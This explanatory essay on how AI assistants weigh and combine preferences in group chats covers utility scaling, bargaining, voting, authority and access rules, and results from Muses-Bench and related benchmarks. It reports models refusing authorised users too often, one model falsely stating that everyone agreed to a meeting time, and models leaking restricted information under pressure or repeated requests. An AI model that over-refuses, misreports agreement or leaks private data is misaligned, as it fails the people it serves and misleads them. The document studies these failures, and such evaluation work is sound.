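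The objection is convincing against an assistant that learns only from choices, but less so against one that can also use reasons. If a Friday launch would make Ana miss a funeral, and Ben wants Friday only because he expects less competition for press coverage that day, most colleagues would agree that Ana's loss would be greater, based on shared judgements about what matters in a life. A language model can at least read the messages in which Ana and Ben give their reasons. It would still need to recognise those reasons correctly, and the group would need to accept its judgement.

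### Ways round the comparison

A designer can instead normalise everyone's utilities by convention, for example by giving each person 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. Ben's original and doubled numbers then become identical, and Wednesday wins with 2.22 against 1.86 for Friday. This gives everyone the same range of influence, much as everyone gets one vote. The drawback is that someone who hardly cares gets the same range too. Chen's utilities span only 4 points, against 9 for Ana and Ben, so each of Chen's original points gets 2.25 times as much influence as one of theirs.

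The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone lists a launch tonight, before the tests have finished, worth −20 to Ana, 1 to Ben and 0 to Chen. Wednesday is better for all three. But the new option stretches Ana's range from 9 points to 30, so the difference between Wednesday and Friday becomes much smaller in her rescaled utilities, and she has less influence over which of them wins. Friday now wins with 2.57 against 2.46.

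Fickinger and colleagues scale each person's utilities to add up to 1, which requires a fixed zero point. Adding 10 to each of Ben's four utilities doesn't change his preferences, but it raises their sum from 20 to 60, which cuts his influence to a third of what it was.

Bargaining theory avoids comparisons in another way, by measuring each person's gain over what happens if the group fails to agree. In John Nash's solution, published in 1950, the group chooses the option with the largest product of these gains. If the launch slips when the colleagues can't agree, postponing is the fallback. Wednesday then scores $6 \times 3 \times 4 = 72$ and Friday $1 \times 7 \times 3 = 21$, while Monday is out because Ben would rather postpone. Doubling Ben's numbers doubles both products, so Wednesday stays ahead. (Nash's full solution also allows random draws, and here it would choose Friday about one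 time in ten and Wednesday otherwise.)

Bargaining solutions depend on the fallback, which is what happens if nobody agrees, as heavily as sums depend on the scale. If the company calendar already has the launch on Friday, Ben's favourite option, he can keep it by refusing every alternative. Somebody therefore has to decide what the fallback is, and people with a good one do well whether or not they deserve to.

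Money is a more familiar common scale. The assistant could ask how much Ben would pay to move the launch from Wednesday to Friday, and how much Ana would pay to prevent it. But Ben might offer more because he is richer. Having a language model estimate the amounts would add the inconsistencies described above.

| Rule | What it needs beyond each person's own preferences | A change that moves the choice from Wednesday to Friday without changing those preferences |
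|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | A common unit | Double Ben's numbers |
| Largest minimum | A common unit and zero point | Subtract 6 from each of Ben's numbers |
| Largest sum after rescaling from 0 to 1 | An agreed list of options | Add the launch tonight |
| Largest product of gains | An agreed fallback | Make Friday the fallback |

With the original numbers and postponing as the fallback, all four rules choose Wednesday. If several defensible rules give the same answer, an assistant can recommend it without settling the comparison problem. If they disagree, the assistant can show the group which assumption causes the disagreement.

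### What rankings can settle

An assistant may know only how each person ranks the options. Ana prefers Monday, then Wednesday, Friday and postponing. Ben's order is Friday, Wednesday, postponing, Monday, and Chen's is Wednesday, Friday, Monday, postponing. Everyone ranks Wednesday above postponing, so the assistant can rule out postponing without knowing how strongly anyone feels. Doubling the numbers that represent a person's preferences doesn't affect this result, because their ranking stays the same.

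The rankings can't narrow the list further, because different utilities that fit them give different winners. Wednesday has the highest total under the original numbers, and Friday has the highest when Ben's numbers are doubled. If we triple Ana's numbers instead, Monday wins with 35, against 33 for Wednesday and 21 for Friday.

In general, if the rankings contain no ties, rankings alone eliminate the dominated options and no others, whatever the size of the group. Suppose each person is almost indifferent between an undominated option and everything they rank above it, but strongly dislikes everything they rank below it. Nobody then loses much if the group chooses that option. Every other option is strongly disliked by at least one person, because otherwise it would dominate the first. The first option therefore has the highest total utility, so the rankings alone can't eliminate it.

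A voting rule can go further by ignoring how strong each person's preferences are. Wednesday beats Monday with the votes of Ben and Chen, and it beats Friday with the votes of Ana and Chen. It would still win if Friday mattered to Ben a hundred times as much as the date mattered to anyone else. Majority voting counts everyone's preference equally instead of comparing utilities, a choice that a group may reasonably accept for a launch date and reject when one member has far more to lose.

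Knowing only each person's favourite option is worse still. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if a single person reliably picks their favourite, an assistant that watches and then copies that choice loses nothing. With several people, the assistant can settle on an option with a lower total value and lose the same amount in every later round, as in the three-action example where nobody demonstrates the best compromise.

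Fickinger and colleagues propose a way to recover the rankings through actions. The assistant hands control to one person at a time and carries out an action only if that person hasn't chosen it before, so they have to move down their list to get anything more done. The assistant also sometimes acts at random. They measure the result by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible total to the expected total the assistant achieves. With $M$ options, the distortion is at most a constant times $\sqrt{M \log M}$.

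This guarantee depends on the convention that each person's utilities add up to 1. Without it, an assistant that always chose Wednesday for the three colleagues could fall short by any factor, because their rankings are consistent with Monday having a utility of a million for Ana and every other date having almost none for anyone. The bound also weakens as the number of options grows, so a short list helps even when the assistant has complete rankings.

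### When someone has said nothing

If Chen hasn't spoken, the assistant can no longer safely rule out postponing. Ana and Ben both prefer Wednesday, but Chen might know that a security review is unfinished and prefer postponing to every date. Postponing would then be Pareto-optimal. It would also have the highest equal-weight sum only if Chen scored it more than 9 points above Wednesday, because Ana and Ben's combined score for it is 9 points below their combined score for Wednesday.

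Chen's preferences can't remove Monday, Wednesday or Friday from the list if Ana and Ben have no ties in their rankings. These dates are undominated for Ana and Ben, and any option that dominated one of them for all three people would also have to be better for both Ana and Ben. Learning a missing person's preferences can therefore restore an option that the assistant has eliminated, but can't eliminate one that it has kept. The assistant can present the three dates as serious candidates while waiting for Chen, provided that it also keeps the option of postponing on the list.

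It might instead treat silence as consent. How much this tells it depends on how often people who object stay silent. Let $q$ be the initial probability that Chen objects to Wednesday, $a$ the chance that Chen stays silent when objecting, and $b$ the chance that Chen stays silent when content. Then

$$P(\text{objects} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 20% and $b$ is 60%. If half of those who object stay silent, Chen's silence lowers the probability of an objection only to about 17%. If only a tenth of them stay silent, the probability falls to 4%. Silence is good evidence of consent when people who object usually speak up, but almost no evidence when they usually don't, or when Chen may not have read the message. The same formula applies to a polite "fine by me", where $a$ is the probability that someone who objects would say it and $b$ is the probability that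 someone who is content would.

Language models often fail to collect missing information, even simple facts. In a scheduling test by Yang and colleagues, a model had to find a meeting time for several simulated people. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases overall. Its success rate was 85.2% when people gave their availability at the start and 75.0% when they revealed some of it only if asked. A weaker model, Llama 3 70B, often chose a time before asking for the missing availability.

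The models had more trouble dealing with several speakers than with the missing information itself. For four of the models, Yang and colleagues left everyone's calendars unchanged but let a single organiser answer for the whole group, and success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. This suggests that the models had trouble keeping track of who had said what, though using a single organiser also removed any negotiation between speakers. The absolute success rates depend on the simulation, because using a weaker model to play the people lowered them by 3 to 28 points.

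Some assistants are designed to ask quiet members for their views. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), the facilitator's instructions are to identify which of three participants has recently contributed the least substance and invite that person by name to contribute, in at most 75 words. The instructions in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) are to label each written opinion as agreement, disagreement or unclear, and to report agreement only if more than half of all opinions agree. Unclear opinions therefore count towards the total but not as support. In a group chat, the assistant would also need a list of members, since someone who has written nothing leaves no opinion to label.

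### Language models that combine preferences

Early systems for writing group statements asked everyone for an opinion first, so that no one's view was missing. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a model to predict how much each participant would like a proposed statement, and used the predictions to pick one for the group. People preferred its statements to those of an ordinary prompted model more than 70% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the result.

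The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024, used predicted rankings instead. It wrote several statements, predicted how each participant would rank them, combined the rankings by a voting method and revised the winner in response to participants' criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators in 56% of comparisons. Because it combined rankings, it didn't have to compare how strongly people felt, but it still relied on accurate predictions.

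More recent designs also keep individual views separate. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) has a model continue a statement from one participant's point of view at a time, and uses social choice to combine these views. One method in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) has a model choose a consensus statement from the texts alone, while another also supplies complete rankings from 20 voters, so the model no longer has to infer what those voters prefer.

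Group recommendation starts after everyone's ratings have been collected. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) gave four open models random ratings from 0 to 100 by groups of four invented users. The models had to recommend ten items without being told how to combine the ratings. With 25 items to choose from, their lists scored between 0.89 and 0.92 against lists ranked by total rating, on a measure where 1 means full agreement between two top-ten lists. Random lists scored 0.67. Gemma 3 scored higher, at 0.95, against a list made by ranking items only by their highest individual rating.

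These models mostly behaved as if they were adding ratings at face value, which makes them vulnerable to the problem with Ben's doubled numbers. Their explanations would not reliably have alerted users to this. With 25 items, 97.2% of Phi 4's explanations mentioned averaging, but only 21.4% of Llama 3.1's did, and 76.2% of Llama 3.1's cited popularity without defining it.

A model could instead pick a rule to suit the group. For *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) trained a model on 890 human judgements of whether a recommendation was fair, satisfying and likely to win agreement. Their system applied six rules to a group's ratings, used the model to predict how people would judge each result, and recommended the result with the best predicted scores. Across 16 invented groups, it used the sum six times, a rule based on taking turns four times, and the other four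 rules a total of six times.

The researchers then had 284 people judge the recommendations on a scale from −3 to 3. The adaptive system scored 0.82 for fairness, against 0.61 for taking turns and 0.51 for the sum. The overall difference in fairness between the methods wasn't statistically significant, but the adaptive system did significantly better than the sum in groups split into two camps. Taking turns scored slightly higher for satisfaction, at 0.70 against 0.68. The judges were all outsiders looking at invented ratings, so the results show which compromises look fair to an observer, not which ones group members would accept.

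With Ben's doubled numbers, Friday has the largest sum and Wednesday has the largest minimum. The ratings don't determine which rule to use, which leaves the question of who should choose it. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 1,200 such conflicts between two people choosing among five options. When the request didn't mention who should decide how to combine the preferences, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases.

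When the users reserved the choice for themselves, only one response to these conflicts recommended an option prematurely. Nearly all the others showed how different rules led to different options and asked which the users wanted. When the users left the choice to the model, all three models always recommended an option, but they differed in how often they favoured the sum or the minimum. Arithmetic errors didn't cause this difference, since each model applied both rules correctly when told to.

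Du gave the models each person's rating of every option, which made the task easier than a group chat. In half of the cases, the instructions also said that both people's ratings meant the same thing, and in the rest the models saw film ratings on a shared star scale. A sentence reserving the choice of rule for the users worked under those conditions. In a chat where Chen is silent and Ben may be louder than Ana without caring more, the assistant would have to ask for the missing preferences before it could tell whether the choice of rule mattered.

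## Authority and access rules in place of weights

Designers of group assistants often specify who outranks whom and who may see what, instead of estimating everyone's utilities and weighting them. If somebody has told an assistant whose request takes precedence, it can choose a launch date without knowing how much the date matters to each colleague.

Companies that train language models rank the sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply when OpenAI, developers and users want different things. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* lists three types of principal: Anthropic, operators (such as businesses that build products on its models) and users. The model should usually trust them in that order, but the order isn't a strict hierarchy. Users have some entitlements that an operator can't override,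 and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust.

Colleagues in a group chat are all users, so these levels alone don't put Ana above Ben. Under Anthropic's rules, an operator could put her above him by giving her as much trust as the operator has. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a finer system, in which each instruction can have its own privilege number and the assistant follows the one with the higher privilege when two conflict. End users don't assign these numbers. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the accompanying test has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of privilege, and that handling so many levels remains an unsolved problem.

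### The formulation behind Muses-Bench

Yang and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form for groups of users. In slightly simplified notation, the assistant chooses the action $a$ that solves

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,U_i(a),$$

where $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility, $w_i$ is a weight of zero or more that somebody supplies from outside, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of permitted actions. A precedence rule forbids any action that satisfies one person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority. An access rule forbids any action that reveals private information to people without permission to see it. No gain in the sum can justify breaking either rule.

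Muses-Bench, their set of tests, measures compliance with given rules, so each of its three tasks fixes the weights and utilities in advance.

| Task | Weights | Hard rule | What the utility measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Higher authority always comes first | A lower-ranked request can't override a conflicting higher-ranked one | How many of a person's checkable requirements the reply meets |
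| Controlling access | No ranking, only a list of authorised people for each resource | Nobody else may receive the contents | Whether authorised people get the contents and others don't |
| Scheduling a meeting | Equal | The time must suit every required attendee | Whether people can attend |

### What strict priority implies

Under strict priority, the assistant picks the option the highest-ranked person likes best. It uses the preferences of lower-ranked people, in order, only to break any remaining ties. If Ana ranks first, the launch is on Monday, which has a lower total than Wednesday and is Ben's worst outcome.

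Monday is still Pareto-optimal. Strict priority always leads to a Pareto-optimal option if the assistant knows everyone's preferences. Suppose some alternative were at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Everyone ranked above the highest-ranked person who gains would be indifferent, so the assistant would have used that person's preference to break the tie and chosen the alternative.

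| Who ranks first | Launch date | Ana | Ben | Chen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Monday | 10 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Ben | Friday | 2 | 10 | 5 | 17 |
| Chen | Wednesday | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 |

All three dates are Pareto-optimal, so the assistant passes this weak test whichever colleague it obeys, even if it ignores the other two.

Strict priority is attractive because it needs so little information. Once the assistant knows that Ana prefers Monday to everything else, it chooses Monday, even if Ben doubles his numbers or Chen reports nothing. Nobody gains by misreporting their preferences either, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that few other rules have this property. But the assistant ignores how much people care. If Ana valued Wednesday at 9.9, it would still choose Monday, leaving her 0.1 better off than Wednesday would, Ben 5 worse off and Chen 2 worse off.

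In practice, the assistant ranks people's requests, which contain less information than their utilities. If Ana asks for "any day before Thursday", Monday and Wednesday both satisfy her request, so the assistant follows Ben's preference and moves the launch to Wednesday. The outcome depends on whether she states her favourite or only her limits. Ranking requests can also lose the guarantee of Pareto-optimality. Suppose Ana asks only to avoid Friday, Ben asks only to avoid Monday, and Chen asks for nothing. Wednesday and postponing both satisfy every request, so an assistant that counts only satisfied requests might postpone, although all three would prefer Wednesday.

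A designer can soften strict priority by turning authority into weights. *Harness-MU* protects the core goals of the highest-ranked people absolutely, then weights everyone's remaining wishes by an increasing linear or quadratic function of their authority level. Suppose the date isn't a core goal for anyone and, on the Muses-Bench scale, Ana is a manager at level 6, Ben a senior engineer at level 4 and Chen a junior designer at level 2. Wednesday beats Monday by 78 to 72 with linear weights but loses by 372 to 392 with quadratic weights. An organisation chart doesn't determine which function to use, so the designer again faces the problem of choosing weights.

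Access rules remove some actions before the assistant compares the rest, so its choice is Pareto-optimal only among the permitted actions. If Chen knows about an unfinished security review that Ana and Ben aren't allowed to know about, the assistant can't mention it to them, even if all three would choose to postpone once Ana and Ben knew.

### How the tests work

Yang and colleagues simulate an office in which each user has a job, a temperament, an attitude to security and an authority level, which ranges from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a top executive.

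The instruction task has two parts. In the first, which has 304 scenarios with two to ten users, the model receives an overall objective and everyone's requests, then lists which requests it accepts and which it refuses. The F1 score compares the requests it accepts with the correct ones. The second uses separate scenarios, in which the model must write replies that meet requirements a program can check, such as a word limit. When requests conflict in this part, only the highest-ranked users' requirements count.

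In the access task, the model controls access to a restricted resource and has a list of the people who may see it. Its privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who get nothing restricted from it, and its usefulness score is the share of authorised users who get what they ask for. The 216 scenarios include ordinary requests and attempts to talk the model into breaking the rule, for example with false claims or pressure. The scheduling task has another 216 scenarios, in which people give their availability either at the start or only when asked.

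To check whether the scenarios were realistic, Yang and colleagues recruited people online to rate 30 access cases and 30 scheduling cases, with three raters for each. On a five-point scale, the cases averaged 4.18 for plausibility and 4.75 for whether they required telling users apart. The raters also saw a model's reply to each case, and the replies averaged 4.67 for whether they broke the stated rule or missed the goal. Since nearly all of these replies were failures, the ratings support the benchmark's judgment when it records a failure, but they can't be used to estimate how many failures it misses. Nobody rated the instruction task this way.

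### Results for the strongest models

The table gives scores out of 100 for the five of the 26 models with the highest averages.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Usefulness | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
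| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.1 | 86.6 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 67.1 |

Choosing whose request to follow and carrying it out are partly separate skills. Grok 3 Mini scored 68.2 for choosing requests and 88.4 for carrying them out, while the small model Qwen3 4B scored 83.8 and 57.9. GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1 for choosing, mainly because it accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have.

Scheduling was the hardest task for most of the strong models, and success fell as groups grew towards 20 people. In one failure, a participant told Llama 3 70B that he could meet on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00. The model wrote that everyone had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30.

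Letting a single organiser speak for everyone raised success by 15 to 32 points. The gain was largest for GPT-5.2, which went from 63.0% to 94.4% when participants gave their availability at the start. Having to ask for missing availability still lowered success with a single organiser by 4 to 17 points for three of the four models.

### Aligned and conflicting requests

Yang and colleagues found that nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted than when they were compatible. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

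The researchers' control experiment supports conflict as the cause of the lower scores for only some models. They gave four models one user's request at a time from the same scenarios, so that no requests could conflict. If conflict were the cause, the difference in scores between the 187 compatible scenarios and the 368 conflicting ones should have disappeared.

| Model | Points lower in conflicting scenarios, all requests present | Points lower, one user's request at a time |
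|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.8 | −4.3 |

Most or all of the difference disappeared for GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 30B but remained for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the conflicting scenarios probably contain requirements that are harder to meet in any setting. The comparison is rough because it used one user from each compatible scenario and every top-ranked user from each conflicting one. Still, it suggests that confusion about who is in charge doesn't explain the whole fall in accuracy.

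Stating the rules more clearly didn't reliably help either. Yang and colleagues added a verified register of users, roles and authority levels, with an explicit procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3 30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the changes for the other two models weren't statistically significant. Removing all but the top-ranked users from the conversation before giving it to the model raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 15.3 points. Qwen3 30B's accuracy fell by 5.2 points, though this could be noise. Yang and colleagues suggest that lower-ranked users' requests sometimes contain context the model needs for the task.

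### Privacy and usefulness

A model that refuses everyone would score 100 for privacy and 0 for usefulness, so the two scores have to be read together. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed almost nothing to unauthorised users but served only 60.4% of authorised ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served 97.5% of authorised users but scored only 77.3 for privacy. GLM-5.3 did well on both, so the trade-off doesn't have to be as large as it is for most models.

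Privacy scores also tended to fall during a conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. For five models, Yang and colleagues compared the first and last replies in the same conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.6 to 77.8 and Qwen3 30B from 99.4 to 92.6, but Gemini 3 Pro lost less than a point and GPT-5.2 lost nothing. Repeated attempts would produce some decline even if the risk in each round stayed the same. With a constant risk of 1.4%, its first-round rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have fallen to about 87 over ten independent rounds, so repetition probably explains only part of its decline.

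Yang and colleagues repeated the same episodes with a single speaker to test whether the other people in the conversation mattered.

| Model | Privacy with others present | Privacy with one speaker | Usefulness with others present | Usefulness with one speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3 | 89.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2 | 94.0 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
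| Qwen3 30B | 96.9 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 98.8 |

All four models served authorised people better when nobody else was there, so the presence of unauthorised users seems to make models refuse too much. With only one speaker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected restricted information better, but GPT-5.2, which had a perfect privacy score in the group, leaked it in 32% of episodes. A perfect privacy score in a group may therefore not carry over to a private chat with the same model. Yang and colleagues suggest that legitimate users remind models like GPT-5.2 of the policy, but their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

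In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent effect in the opposite direction from GPT-5.2's. In their 562 synthetic workplace conversations, a colleague asks an ordinary work question of an assistant that speaks for one employee and knows private facts about that person. The researchers kept the conversation the same and told the model either that only the colleague would see its answer or that the group would. Six of the seven models leaked private facts more often when the group would see the answer. GPT-5.5's leak rate rose from 14.2% to 26.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 9.9% to 23.5%.

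These results are compatible because the two experiments change different things. Ruzzetti and colleagues change who will read the answer, and nobody in their conversations is trying to obtain a secret. Yang and colleagues remove the other speakers and their messages. A larger audience can make careless disclosure more likely even if the other people's messages help a model resist pressure.

Both benchmarks also treat each conversation separately, whereas an office assistant might remember earlier ones. *PiSAs* (2026), a privacy benchmark with cooperative users, lists this as a limitation of its own design, because information an assistant properly uses for one task may surface in a later one. In their review, Chen and colleagues report that deletion and access controls in assistants with shared memory didn't always restrict information consistently for different users.

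### Enforcing the rules outside the model

Because access rules are explicit, ordinary software can enforce them. *Harness-MU* does this in four steps. One component looks up each user's permissions before the model runs, and another plans how to treat each request based on everyone's authority. The model then writes each person's reply separately, without seeing the other users' histories. Finally, a checker replaces any reply that contains text the recipient isn't allowed to see.

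On the access task from Muses-Bench, this system had a privacy score of 100 with all four models tested. Before the checker intervened, their scores ranged from 93.2 to 99.8. The perfect score is limited evidence of privacy because the checker searches replies for the same list of protected strings that the benchmark run uses to count leaks. A paraphrase missing from the list would get past both.

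The improvement in usefulness is better evidence for the design, because a filter that only blocks text can't produce such a gain. Usefulness rose from 59.7 to 98.9 for the DeepSeek model in the longest conversations, and from 25.7 to 58.9 for the GPT model. Separate replies probably contributed, since usefulness also rose when Yang and colleagues removed the other speakers.

On the instruction task, the system runs the same checks that determine the score and reports any missed requirements to the model, which should improve accuracy somewhat. But when requests were compatible, these corrections accounted for only 7.9 points of the GPT model's 48.9-point gain in accuracy, and the rest came from other parts of the design.

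Some rules require one action before another can begin, such as getting a manager's approval. *Org-Agent* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to divide the users' requests into small steps and record which steps depend on others. The software then runs the steps in an order that respects those dependencies and gives the model the relevant rules at each step. In the launch example, it could ask Ana for approval before it announced a date. This only works if the model identifies the dependency correctly, so enforcement still depends partly on the model's judgement.

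### Where the ranking comes from

Simulated offices leave out much of what gives authority its meaning in a real office, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic personas can't capture the full range of organisational norms. Replacing the model that plays the users lowered scheduling success but didn't significantly change privacy in the access task. The results are better evidence of whether an assistant follows a ranking than of whether people would accept that ranking.

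Yang and colleagues call their authority hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They say that a real assistant should derive authority from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest its decisions. They warn that using seniority alone could reinforce existing inequalities of power. A model may rely on seniority even when instructed not to. In one experiment, they usually gave the highest authority to people with junior titles, and told the models that authority depended on who owned the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while the other three models' accuracy barely changed.

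Ownership is a more reasonable basis than seniority for many decisions, but unlike strict priority, it doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome. Suppose Ana owns the launch date and Ben owns the press campaign. Ana wants an early launch and a large campaign, and Ben wants the opposite. Each cell gives Ana's utility and then Ben's.

| | Large campaign | Small campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Early launch | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |
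| Late launch | 6, 6 | 1, 10 |

Ana does better with an early launch whatever Ben decides, and Ben does better with a small campaign whatever Ana decides. If the assistant follows Ana on the launch date and Ben on the campaign size, both get 4, although a late launch with a large campaign would give both 6. Amartya Sen made a related argument about individual rights in 1970. An assistant that respects ownership can still avoid the loss by showing Ana and Ben the better combination and asking both to agree to it.

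## Who counts as a principal when membership changes

Authority levels, access rules and weights are assigned to particular people, so somebody has to list those people first. The formal models and Muses-Bench take that list as given, but an office channel doesn't come with one. Colleagues join projects, change teams and go on leave, contractors come in for a month, and the assistant's replies affect people who never read them.

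Being a principal is different from being able to instruct the assistant or paying for it. The right-hand column below gives a suggested default for a shared decision such as the launch date.

| Role | Connection to the assistant | Principal for the launch date? |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Belongs to the channel and reads the replies | Yes, if the decision belongs to the channel |
| Prompter | Made the request that the assistant is answering | Yes, but usually not the only one |
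| Administrator | Decides which tools and data the assistant can use | Not because of that job |
| Paying organisation | Pays for the work and sets policies | Yes, but a person has to state its interests |
| Guest | Takes part from outside the organisation | Only if the group has given the guest a say |
| Absent colleague | Has a stake but isn't reading the channel | Yes |
| Person recorded or discussed | Appears in the conversation or its record | Usually not |

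Someone who isn't a principal can still have rights. If Ana and Ben mention a supplier's illness, the supplier gets no say in the launch date, but the assistant still shouldn't mention the illness elsewhere. Such a person's rights limit what the assistant may do, even though the weighted sum doesn't include their utility.

### When someone joins

Suppose Dana, who runs customer support, joins the launch channel as a full member. Her utilities are 9 for Monday, 2 for Wednesday, 3 for Friday and 8 for postponing.

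| Option | Ana, Ben and Chen together | Dana | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Wednesday | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Friday | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Postpone | 6 | 8 | 14 |

With equal weights, the choice moves from Wednesday to Monday, even though none of the original three members changed their mind. Postponing still has the lowest total, but no other option dominates it any longer, because Dana prefers postponing to Wednesday and Friday, and Ben prefers it to Monday.

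Wednesday remains Pareto-optimal for the same reason that Chen's missing preferences couldn't rule out a date. If none of the original members is indifferent between any two options, any option that dominated Wednesday for all four people would already have dominated it for the first three. Newcomers can therefore add options to the Pareto-optimal list but can't remove any.

This result can fail when all the original members are indifferent between two options. If the original three didn't care whether a Wednesday launch happened at 9:00 or 14:00, both times could be Pareto-optimal. Once Dana joins and prefers 14:00, that time dominates 9:00. If the assistant can choose by random draw, the condition must also exclude draws that all the original members value exactly as much as the option being tested.

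The result guarantees that Wednesday stays on the list, but not that it stays at the top. Wednesday led Monday by 4 points, and Dana prefers Monday by 7, so Wednesday stays ahead only if Dana's weight is below 4/7. An assistant that follows the weighted-sum theorem still needs somebody to decide how much weight a newcomer gets.

Dana's arrival also ends the agreement between the four rules discussed earlier, all of which chose Wednesday for the original group.

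| Rule | Choice after Dana joins |
|---|---|
| Largest sum | Monday |
| Largest minimum | Wednesday and Friday tie, with a minimum of 2 |
| Largest sum after rescaling from 0 to 1 | Monday, with 2.50 against 2.22 for Wednesday |
| Largest product of gains over postponing | Postpone, because every date leaves Ben or Dana worse off |

Majority voting doesn't help either, since every pair of dates now ties two to two. The assistant therefore has to ask the group which rule to use. The colleagues might reasonably answer that they settled the date before Dana came, so she has no vote on it. But that is a decision about membership, which they have to make themselves.

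A designer could keep the list fixed by including possible newcomers from the start. Critch and Russell define utilities over whole courses of events, which can include Dana's arrival. Their theorem then applies unchanged, but the designer needs utilities and weights for everyone who might join. This is plausible for a team that knows it will hire one support manager in March, but not for a chat that anyone with a link can enter.

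### When someone leaves

Departures can make a Pareto-optimal option dominated. The table starts from the original three colleagues and removes one of them.

| Who leaves | Equal-weight choice | Date that becomes dominated |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Friday, by 15 to 12 | Monday |
| Ben | Monday, by 14 to 13 | Friday |
| Chen | Wednesday, by 13 to 12 | None |

Friday was Pareto-optimal only because Ben liked it best. Ana and Chen both prefer Wednesday, so if the team had agreed on Friday for Ben's sake, his departure would leave them with a date they both like less. An assistant that carries out a plan over several weeks should therefore check it again when somebody leaves. When somebody joins, the old plan may no longer be the best compromise, but it will still be Pareto-optimal unless the existing members were all indifferent between it and an option the newcomer prefers.

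The assistant also has to work out why a member left. If Ben moves to another company, his interest in the date probably ends. If he leaves the channel because it sends too many notifications, or goes on holiday, he still has to run the press campaign. An assistant that served only the people present would let Ana wait until Ben was away and then get the date set for Monday.

Ana could gain in the same way by removing Ben or by inviting Dana. She wouldn't have to misreport her preferences, so a rule that makes people report honestly doesn't prevent this. Strict priority is less vulnerable, because if Ana ranks first, the launch is on Monday no matter who joins below her. But anyone who can add people above her can still change the date.

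According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), anyone in a group could share the link that let others join, and members could remove anyone except the group's creator. These fairly loose rules are reasonable for planning a dinner, but an assistant that added up everyone's wishes under them would favor the member who was quickest to invite friends.

### Whose access the assistant uses

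Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have each built an assistant for group conversations, and each made a different choice about whose information the assistant should use.

Microsoft's Copilot can join a group chat in Teams, where members ask it questions by name. Each answer draws on the data of the person who asks, including the documents, chats and channels they can open. If Ana can open the test results and Ben can't, they may get different answers when they ask whether the product is ready. When an answer draws on sources that some members can't open, the person who asked sees a preview and decides whether to share it.

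Members without a Copilot licence can read the answers but can't ask anything, so the assistant affects them even though they can't instruct it directly. The shared chat keeps its earlier prompts and responses (Herskowitz, 2025, *Introducing Teams Mode for Microsoft 365 Copilot*), so people who join later can read them too. Ana might approve an answer for Ben and Chen this week, and Dana might join and read it next week. Microsoft still described the feature as a public preview in July 2026.

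Copilot doesn't necessarily favor Ana when it draws on her data. It could use her files to write a balanced summary or a biased one. The weights assigned to each principal determine how Copilot should use the information it can access.

In Claude Tag, which puts Anthropic's Claude models into the messaging service Slack, Claude has its own accounts instead of acting as a particular user. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for this. The assistant may keep working long after the person who asked has logged off, and several people may direct the same task, so no one person's permissions would always be right. An administrator sets what Claude can reach in each channel.

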